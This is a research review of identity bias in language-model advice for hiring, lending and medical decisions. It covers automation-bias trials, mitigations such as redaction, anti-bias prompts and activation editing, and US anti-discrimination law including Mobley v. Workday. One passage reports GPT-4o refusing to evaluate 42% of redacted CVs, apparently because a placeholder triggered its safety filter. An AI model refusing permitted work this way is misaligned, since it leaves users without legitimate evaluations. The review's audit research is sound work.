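Newer experiments confirm that doctors change their minds when a language model disagrees with them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman using the same script. After the doctors saw advice from GPT-4, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman.

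The advice helped both patients about equally. But the prepared advice was the same for both, so the trial doesn't show what doctors would do with advice that differed by race or sex. It also involved only one case, with 25 doctors for each patient.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

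Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Convincing evidence can make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a language model that cited its sources. The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

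The doctors' mistakes depended heavily on the model's citations. When the model was wrong, doctors who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where the model's sources didn't seem to support it, but in only 8 of 23 where they did. The samples are small, but the difference is very large.

None of these trials on newer models varied the advice with the patient's identity. Biased advice may be even harder to catch than the errors the trials tested, because "wait and see" and "order a scan" can both be defensible for a borderline patient. The doctor would have no reason to object to either, even if the model recommended waiting more often for women.

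### The case for people and models together

Field experiments with fictitious job applicants show that human reviewers are biased too. A reviewer who follows a fairly neutral model may therefore treat people better than one who ignores it. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which automated CV screening with a simple language model reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. In the European experiment, too, advice from the fair model removed the professionals' preference for women, though not their bias by nationality.

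Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with a model as without one. This is evidence against a plausible benefit of sharing a model, which is that the same recommendation might pull recruiters with different preferences towards the same answer, making an applicant's chances depend less on who opens the file. Consistency would also be no benefit if every recruiter followed the same biased model.

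The best evidence that reviewers correct a biased tool comes from Kaya and Bogers, who analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex handled between 2023 and 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could check the list or skip it. The researchers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

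| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiter chose from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiter skipped the list and searched alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiter checked the list, then searched for more | 0.85 |

Recruiters partly corrected the software's imbalance, and those who combined its list with their own search got closest to equal rates. The ratio between the rates also rose at each step, from viewing a CV to opening it to contacting the candidate, which is consistent with closer attention helping.

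A major strength is that recruiters made these decisions in real hiring. But the recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ in other ways. The ratios also compare women and men across all available CVs, not just among equally qualified candidates. Jobindex hides names, photos and sex from its recruiters, which may have made their choices fairer. Kaya works for Jobindex.

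The Jobindex recruiters also had to find other candidates themselves, whereas Wilson's participants had the same five CVs and four minutes. This may explain much of the difference between the two results, though the studies also measured different kinds of bias.

Human review has purposes besides catching bias. *Better together* argues that it brings empathy into the decision and provides accountability, because an AI system can't be held liable. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't mean that person will reliably detect biased advice.

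### What form of review the evidence supports

Asking reviewers to be careful is not enough, since trained doctors and forewarned professionals still followed bad advice. Asking them to make their own judgement first doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the doctors in Chanda's study did that and still gave up correct answers. An early judgement is useful mainly as a record that lets an organisation see which decisions the advice changed, and for whom.

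Warnings about particular cases look more promising than general ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. But this method might miss identity bias, because models that share a bias could all rate a biased recommendation green.

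A better warning for identity bias would show the reviewer how the model's advice would change if the person's identity were different. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes testing individual hiring decisions for bias and sending the suspicious ones to a person. The threshold for flagging a decision is hard to set, because reviewers get more cases than they can handle if it is too sensitive and miss real harm if it is too lax. A threshold that worked on one dataset also worked poorly on another, so each employer would have to set its own.

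Where a flag or a summary of the relevant facts is enough, presenting the model's advice that way is probably safer than giving reviewers an instruction, although they will then make less use of good advice too. Reviewers also need enough time to read the file, permission to disagree with the model, and a sample of the cases it rejected or rated as low priority.

Even a careful reviewer can't see a gap of two percentage points between groups by looking at one file at a time. To find it, the organisation has to compare the model's advice, the reviewers' overrides and the final decisions across groups. If reviewers override the model more often for one group than for another, the organisation can check whether the reviewers are correcting the model's bias or adding their own.

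## Ways to reduce the effect of identity

An organisation that finds a gap can try to shrink it by removing identity cues from the input, telling the model to ignore them, editing the model's internal state, or changing the system around the model.

### Removing names and stated attributes

The simplest fix is to delete names, pronouns and stated attributes from the file before it is given to the model. This takes little work, and the deleted text can't affect the model's advice.

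In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested removing names from 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each CV from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names, and the female versions scored 0.16 points higher on average. When a program replaced the name with a placeholder, the difference almost disappeared. That was nearly guaranteed, because the male and female versions differed only in the name, whereas real CVs contain other clues to gender.

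GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted files, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. Giving every candidate the same ordinary name might avoid this, but the researchers didn't try it.

Removing names from applications can leave other clues to a candidate's race, as the college test by Karvonen and Marks shows. The candidates had no names, but models favoured those from historically Black colleges, which they could identify from one line about an alumni network. They did so even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The gaps in this test and a companion test with names reached 7.6 points. An employer could delete the college too, but where someone studied may be relevant to the job.

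Less obvious details can also reveal a person's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) started with nameless CVs written for 100 jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended group, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Details in the CV | Ethnicity | Sex |
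|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These details also affected the results. Across 18 models, CVs that suggested a Chinese man usually did best, while those that suggested a Malay or Indian candidate tended to do worst. In head-to-head comparisons with a CV without the added details, the most favoured group won about 6.5 percentage points more often than the least favoured, counting a tie as half a win.

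Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details on purpose, so the effect is probably smaller for real CVs. Some details may also be relevant to the job. For example, a robotics club could suggest technical skill. But employers can usually remove hobbies, and languages the job doesn't require, without losing much useful information. Colleges and career histories are much harder to remove because they include information that recruiters need.

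### Anti-bias instructions

An anti-bias instruction leaves the identity cue in the input and adds an instruction to ignore it. This takes a line or two of text and works with any model, including closed commercial ones.

Attempts to reduce the effect of identity have had widely varying results. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025), two small Gemma 2 models answered yes-or-no questions about patients whose stated race varied. Adding "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" to the prompt reduced the racial difference in four of five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the model overcorrected and became more likely to answer yes for White patients.

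| Task and identity cue | Result with an anti-bias instruction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, names, no employer details | Gaps below 2 points | Karvonen and Marks |
| Hiring, names, employer details and sometimes a strict pass mark | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black candidates | Karvonen and Marks |
| Hiring, names on Japanese CVs | Women's advantage fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points out of 10, which could be chance | Hoffstedde and colleagues |
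| Mortgages, race stated | No clear approval gap, but a smaller gap in interest rates remained | Bowen and colleagues |
| Mortgages, neighbourhood data | Gap shrank or grew, depending on the model and wording | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Clinical questions, race stated | Difference shrank in four tests, overcorrection in one | Ahsan and Wallace |

Nobody has established why instructions work in some settings and fail in others. One possible reason is that some settings have more borderline cases. Without employer details, the four open-weight models that Karvonen and Marks tested accepted 86% to 95% of candidates. When nearly everyone passes, a slight preference rarely changes an answer, so the instruction can look more effective than it is. With employer details, Mistral Small accepted only 40%, so more candidates were probably close to the cutoff. Borderline cases can't be the full explanation,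 though, because a gap also appeared in Gemma 3 27B, which still accepted 83%.

The type of cue may also matter, since a stated race is probably easier to ignore than one implied by a name or neighbourhood. This fits the mortgage results and the Japanese CVs, but not the short hiring prompts, where the instruction seemed to work even though names were the cue.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording of the instruction, so a better one might help. Karvonen and Marks tried four, including a strongly worded one that ruled out both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them. The gaps varied with the wording, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict from the models' internal state which instructions would fail.

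Asking the model for a short explanation before its verdict isn't a dependable fix either. In the Singapore study, the average difference between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models were asked to explain first. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall pattern could be due to chance.

An instruction is still worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but an organisation shouldn't count it as a safeguard before testing it with its own prompt.

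### Activation editing

Activation editing changes the model's activations so that they no longer indicate a person's group. Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps, separately for race and sex.

1. **Average each group.** They ran short texts about White people and about Black people through the model and averaged the activations for each group. Call the two averages m₁ and m₂.

2. **Find and scale the direction.** They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by s, the amount by which that number usually varies:

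   d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

Dividing by s stops numbers that always vary widely from dominating. Rescaling d to a length of 1 then gives u.

3. **Find the midpoint.** The position of any activation v along the direction is v · u, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The midpoint b is halfway between the positions of the two group averages:

   b = (m₁ · u + m₂ · u) / 2

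4. **Shift each case to the midpoint.** While the model reads a CV, the software replaces each activation v with:

   v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose the group averages along u are 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. Activations at 5.5 and 3 both move to 4, and nothing changes in directions perpendicular to u. The software does this for every token in every layer. It treats every CV the same way, so nobody has to know the candidate's race.

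The simpler option of setting the position to zero damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Shifting to the midpoint avoided this and reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when a college was the only clue to the candidate's race, a case where redaction and instructions had both failed.

The side effects depended on the model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates the models accepted when the prompt included employer details.

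| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to removing bias, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate. If the groups were the same size, closing an 11-point gap by accepting more people from the less favoured group would raise the overall rate by only about 5.5 points. The edit probably also changed how the model judged candidates in general, so an employer would need to recheck the pass mark after applying it.

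The method requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that uses GPT or Claude over the internet can't apply it and would have to rely on the developer to do so. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) notes that methods of this kind are still less widely used than other fixes for bias.

#### Internal fixes on loan files

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tried a related method on mortgages. They compared a model's activations for sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white", and extracted a direction for race. They then added or subtracted some of that direction while five open-weight models set interest rates for 197 simulated applicants. Each applicant had a Black and a White version, identified either by a stated race or by attendance at Howard University or Brigham Young University.

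The table shows the average difference between the two versions' rates, whichever version it favoured, in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Model | Race stated, before and after | University only, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4, 9.5 | 16.2, 7.0 |
| Command R | 23.5, 12.8 | 22.1, 17.4 |
| Command R+ | 17.6, 12.0 | 12.2, 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0, 3.9 | 1.3, 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5, 6.1 | 3.6, 3.2 |

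Across all tests, the differences shrank by about a third on average and by about 70% at best, but never disappeared. In one test with a shorter prompt, the average difference fell but the number of applicants affected rose from 58 to 72.

These results may somewhat overstate how well the edits work, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the strength of each edit using the same applications on which they measured its success. A more basic problem is that they edited the model's calculations for only one racial group at a time, to bring that group's rates into line with the other's. A lender using this version would have to know each applicant's race and process the application differently because of it. The midpoint method avoids this.

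The comparison between the two universities may also reflect religion, because almost all students at Brigham Young belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

#### Weaker results in medicine

Ahsan and Wallace tried to suppress the representation of race in the two Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into more interpretable features. One feature responded to mentions of African American patients, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

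Switching this feature off helped with a simple task. When asked to invent patients who abused cocaine, the smaller model made 88% of them Black. The share fell to 64% with an anti-bias instruction and to 46% with the feature switched off. But when the models answered questions about patient records and pain cases, switching off a wider set of race features worked less well than the instruction. Switching them off had no effect in three of five tests and only a slight one in the other two.

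The researchers suggest that in realistic cases, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. If so, removing all of it could also remove information the model needs for a diagnosis. The study used smaller models and a different kind of edit, so it doesn't show that the midpoint method would fail in medicine. But success with CVs doesn't guarantee that activation editing will work on medical records.

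### Changing the system around the model

An organisation that can't edit the model can still change what it asks and how it uses the answers.

**Narrower questions** leave less room for irrelevant cues than broad ones like "How good is this candidate?" If a model is asked "How many years has this person managed a team?", someone can check its answer against the CV. A model could extract such facts and ordinary software could combine them under fixed rules, though a rule that penalised career gaps could still cause disparate impact.

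The evidence for this design is indirect. Cook and Kazinnik tested five models with a prompt that gave only an applicant's race and credit score. When they added income, debts and other financial facts, fewer applicants' interest rates changed with race in four of the models. For Mistral, the share of applicants affected fell from 51% to 23%. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, the average difference in interest rate grew. CRIT, which makes models rate each bank transaction separately, reduced the bias against foreign-looking names but did not remove it from most models.

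**Averaging over rewordings.** If small changes in wording move a score at random, an organisation can submit several versions of a case and average the results. Averaging four independent versions halves the random variation, and averaging nine cuts it to a third. When a model compares two candidates, the organisation should also run the comparison with their order reversed. Each extra run adds to the cost. Averaging also doesn't remove a consistent preference. If a model scores women slightly higher every time, their average scores will be higher too.

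**A purpose-built scorer.** An employer can also use a model trained specifically to match candidates with jobs. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2025) compared one such model, Match Score, with nine general language models on about 10,000 pairs of real candidates and jobs. They work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score.

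| Model | Chance of ranking a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one | Lowest adverse impact ratio by race | Adverse impact ratio by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 85% | 0.957 | 0.933 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75% | 0.809 | 0.850 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 0.774 | 0.997 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 0.684 | 0.919 |

Match Score was the most accurate and had the most equal pass rates by race, while GPT-4o had more equal pass rates by sex. Pass rates were still unequal even though the CVs were redacted and the language models' prompt listed six criteria and forbade judging people on protected attributes.

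The test compared different people, so the ratios may partly reflect real differences in qualifications. Candidates counted as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or an offer. If recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when deciding whom to advance, its accuracy would look better than it was. The language models tested are also at least a year old. The comparison is a reason to consider specialised scorers, but an independent test would be much stronger evidence.

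**Testing after every change.** Tripathy and Buckmann show that a model can treat applicants almost equally in one test and very differently after a change. In their mortgage test, Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. But when the researchers amplified the model's internal signal of race, almost all of the approvals they tested for applicants with White names became denials. They could also create a large gap in favour of White names by changing the prompt without mentioning race, or by retraining a tiny part of the model.

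A lender is unlikely to do any of this on purpose, but Tripathy and Buckmann cite evidence that retraining a model for an unrelated purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards. An organisation should therefore repeat its audit after every model update, and vary proxies as well as names. Tan and colleagues also recommend monitoring for gradual changes in bias once the system is in use.

### Hiding identity or using it

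People disagree about whether fairness requires hiding identity from a model or taking it into account. Those who favor hiding it argue that a person's group shouldn't affect how a decision-maker treats them, and that information a model doesn't have can't influence it directly. The rule is also easy to state and check.

Wang and colleagues object that ignoring group differences can leave existing disadvantages in place. If one group had fewer opportunities, a system given only the results may treat the effects of this as a difference in ability. An organisation that collects no data on identity also can't tell whether its system treats groups differently.

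Part of this disagreement disappears if the organisation uses identity data only to check decisions, not to make them. Anzenberg and colleagues, for example, withheld candidates' declared race and sex from the models and used this information only to compare pass rates. Employers and lenders can do the same.

Deciding what to do about a gap is harder. An employer might drop a requirement for all applicants if it excludes more women than men and doesn't predict performance. Adjusting scores by group, however, would treat two people with the same record differently. Some people see that as a fair correction and others as a new form of discrimination, and better measurement won't resolve that disagreement.

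In medicine, hiding identity can harm patients. If a patient's sex is hidden, a model may fail to suggest a pregnancy test for a woman. Race is less often relevant, but Wang and colleagues cite research by Zink and colleagues in which medical models that ignored group differences could be worse at correcting racial disparities than models that accounted for those differences. Ahsan and Wallace warn that forcing a model to give every racial group the same rate of positive answers could make it ignore relevant clinical features. They tried to remove the influence of race only from tasks where it should not matter.

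General anti-bias instructions can cause a similar problem by pushing a model to treat everyone alike even when the facts differ. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* tests a possible two-step solution. The model first decides whether group membership should matter to the question, then uses that decision to answer. Across ten models and four sets of questions, this method got the best score in 28 of the 40 combinations.

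That score counts only questions on which the groups should get different answers, so a method that made models distinguish between groups more often could raise it without improving their judgement. Some models also made the same mistake in the first step, wrongly deciding that group membership didn't matter. Even when the researchers supplied the correct first decision, the final answer sometimes didn't improve or got worse. The questions were about topics such as affirmative action and cultural appropriation, not patient care.

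A hospital could instead have clinicians decide in advance which patient details the model receives. For abdominal pain, they might include age, sex and pregnancy status but leave out race, income and sexual orientation. This would prevent some of the unjustified differences found in audits, but a fixed list could leave out something that matters in a rare case, such as ancestry when the pain comes from sickle cell disease.

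## What the law requires in the three sectors

Someone who suspects that a language model rated them lower because of their name has to rely mostly on laws that predate such models. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers lenders, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers hospitals and clinics that receive federal money. Several states, New York City and the European Union have added rules on automated decisions.

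### How a court might classify a reaction to a name

Suppose a model recommends interviewing Emily Walker but rejects an otherwise identical candidate with a distinctively Black name. This is disparate treatment in the ordinary sense of the words, but a court may also ask whether anyone intended it.

The argument that advice that changes with a person's identity is disparate treatment rests on the wording of Title VII, which forbids employers to reject someone "because of" race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said the test for this is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. A matched-pair audit applies nearly the same test, changing the applicant's race or sex and checking whether the model's advice changes.

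The argument against calling a model's advice disparate treatment is that such claims usually require intent, and a model has none. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed claims of intentional discrimination against the software company Workday (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). She found that the applicant had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, and that awareness of unequal effects was not enough.

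Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, expect discriminatory intent to be very hard to prove, because the workings of a complex model reveal little about what its developers or users intended. They also doubt that courts would treat a model's use of proxies for race as a racial classification, since the Supreme Court defines that term narrowly.

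Disparate impact doesn't require intent. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises federal agencies, sets out the steps of such a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, sex or another protected characteristic.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
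3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

At the second and third steps, an employer would struggle to defend using a model that reacts to names, because no job requires a particular kind of name and deleting names from CVs is a cheap alternative. The applicant's main problem is the first step, because the disparity may be small. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, which gave an adverse impact ratio of about 0.98. A court could find such a gap too small to matter even if it accepted that chance doesn't explain it.

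The strongest claim therefore probably depends on the cue:

| What the model reacts to | Strongest claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Race or sex stated in the file | Disparate treatment | Proving that a person intended it |
| A name | Disparate treatment, or disparate impact if the gap is large | Proving intent, or a gap too small for a court to act on |
| A college, postcode or career gap | Disparate impact | The cue may be relevant to the decision |
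| Small changes in wording, at random | Probably neither | No group loses overall |

Someone in the last row may have lost a job for no good reason, but discrimination law doesn't generally forbid arbitrary decisions.

An employer that audits its model, finds a gap and keeps using the model is in a harder position. Lin's ruling concerned awareness of unequal effects, and an applicant could argue that knowing a tool gives identical CVs different answers because of race is worse. This argument is largely untested.

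The classification affects what an applicant can win in court. Under Title VII, victims of disparate treatment can seek damages for distress and punitive damages from a jury. A disparate impact claim mainly leads to back pay and an order to change the practice. In the UK and the EU, direct discrimination, the rough equivalent of disparate treatment, doesn't require proof of motive, so the result of a name swap might be stronger evidence there.

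### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, an executive order directed US agencies to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion issued on 9 June 2026 concludes that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race.

The opinion would make these claims much harder to win. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that selection procedures are related to the job. Under that reading, an employer could probably defend almost any screening model that helps identify suitable candidates.

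The opinion doesn't bind courts. Banks and colleagues point out that it can't displace *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that recognised disparate impact in employment, or the 1991 law that wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* makes the same point, but also reports that the EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue, but they now have to find the evidence and pay for the statistical analysis themselves.

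### Gaps that favour women or minorities

Title VII protects everyone, including White people and men. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over in favour of gay colleagues. Some lower courts had required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence in such cases. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement.

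Most of the clear race and sex gaps in recent hiring audits favour Black candidates and women. A White man whom a model rejects because of his name can bring the same claim as a Black woman could, and would find intent just as hard to prove. His lawyers might cite any praise of diversity in the employer's prompt, although Karvonen and Marks found that removing such language barely changed the gaps.

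Correcting a gap can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that White candidates had scored higher as a group, and made no promotions. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. Banks and colleagues think a court could likewise find racial discrimination when an employer learns that its model selects White applicants more often and retrains it, or switches to a less accurate model, to narrow the difference. They oppose that reading of the law. Some legal scholars expect courts to view most such corrections as affirmative action, while others argue that the corrections don't classify anyone by race.

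Whether a correction is lawful probably depends on its type. Deleting names, or shifting every CV to the midpoint of a model's race direction, treats all candidates alike, but Cook and Kazinnik's method treats them differently by race because it edits the model's calculations for one racial group at a time. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is discriminatory if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer whose stated purpose is to give identical CVs identical answers should therefore have a stronger legal defence than one trying to equalise pass rates.

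### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection allegedly came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The screening tools in the case may not be language models, but most of the legal questions would be the same if they were.

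Lin's 2024 order let the disparate impact claims continue and addressed two points that matter for language models. First, Lin accepted that software could plausibly infer Mobley's race and age from proxies. His application stated neither, but it said that he had graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college.

The order also held that a software company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has given it a task employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. Lin gave the example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. If only employers could be liable, nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination. The maker of a spreadsheet isn't liable when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no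 part in the decision.

A general chatbot falls somewhere between these examples. Its developer could argue that a recruiter who pastes in a CV is using it like a spreadsheet, but a recruiter who asks "should we interview this person?" gets the model's judgement instead of applying their own rule, as they would in a spreadsheet.

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on claims added later to the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Companies that run hiring tools from California may therefore face state-law claims from applicants who live elsewhere. Lin also let one applicant argue that the tools screen people out through signs of illness, such as medical leave. A claim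 on behalf of Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Workday called the claims false and said its tools don't make hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Some qualifications, such as the college an applicant attended or an unbroken career, are also proxies for protected traits, though that doesn't show that Workday's tools use them that way.

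The plaintiffs have struggled to get evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 another judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, so attorney-client privilege protected it. The ruling gives companies a reason to run audits through their lawyers. That may encourage testing, but it keeps the results from the people the tools assess.

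More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse class actions that it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the challenged features scored or ranked them at all.
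- The data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include age, so their expert did not analyse it.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Employers everywhere reject most applications, so a list of rejections can't show whether the feature changed an applicant's chances. The missing age data are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

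### City and state rules on hiring tools

Some local rules apply before anyone sues.

| Rule | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 2023 | A yearly independent bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates |
| California, civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Existing discrimination law covers automated tools, and employers must keep records for four years |
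| Illinois, changes to the Human Rights Act | January 2026 | No AI that has the effect of discriminating, no use of postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics, and notice that the employer uses AI |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2026 | Employers can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim |

The Illinois law focuses on discriminatory effects, so an applicant there doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. California's regulations make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim, which gives employers a reason to test and to be willing to show the results.

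New York City's law is the oldest and provides the best evidence of how such rules work in practice. Its audits compare groups by race and sex using a version of the adverse impact ratio, but they don't cover age or disability. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. An audit of real applicants also wouldn't show whether the tool reacts to names.

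Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the law's penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement has been weak so far. The state comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and found that the city's consumer agency had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

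### Lending after the change to Regulation B

Regulation B is the CFPB's rule for applying ECOA. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the CFPB removed the rule's "effects test", another name for disparate impact, with effect from 21 July 2026. The CFPB reasons that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and that these words do not cover unintended effects.

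Disparate treatment remains illegal. If a lender put an applicant's race in a prompt and the model recommended the higher interest rates that Bowen and colleagues found, the lender would have little defence, because the rule bars lenders from considering race at all. Using neutral-looking factors also remains illegal if the lender designed or applied them as proxies in order to favour or disadvantage a group.

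That leaves a gap in the law when nobody intended the unequal result. A lender would struggle to justify giving a model the percentage of minority residents in a neighbourhood, but if it gave only the property's address, it could say that the model needed the address to value the house, even if the model treated some neighbourhoods worse.

The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only spoken or written words and images that the lender knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. A chatbot's message is a written statement, so an openly discriminatory one could break the rule, but giving some borrowers vaguer answers or less encouragement probably wouldn't.

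#### What other laws still cover

The Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act allows disparate impact claims if the plaintiff can trace the disparity to a specific policy and the lender has no valid justification. The CFPB's change doesn't affect that decision, so mortgage applicants keep a protection that people seeking car loans, credit cards or business loans may have lost under federal law.

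State law in New York and Illinois still allows disparate impact claims over credit of any kind, according to Greenberg Traurig. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal. Borrowers can also still argue in court that ECOA itself covers disparate impact, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But the Justice Department sided with the CFPB in a second opinion in June 2026.

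#### The lawsuit against the change

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks a federal court in Washington to overturn the rule. The other plaintiffs are the advocacy group Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test for bias. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the plaintiffs say that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB didn't respond to substantive comments before adopting it.

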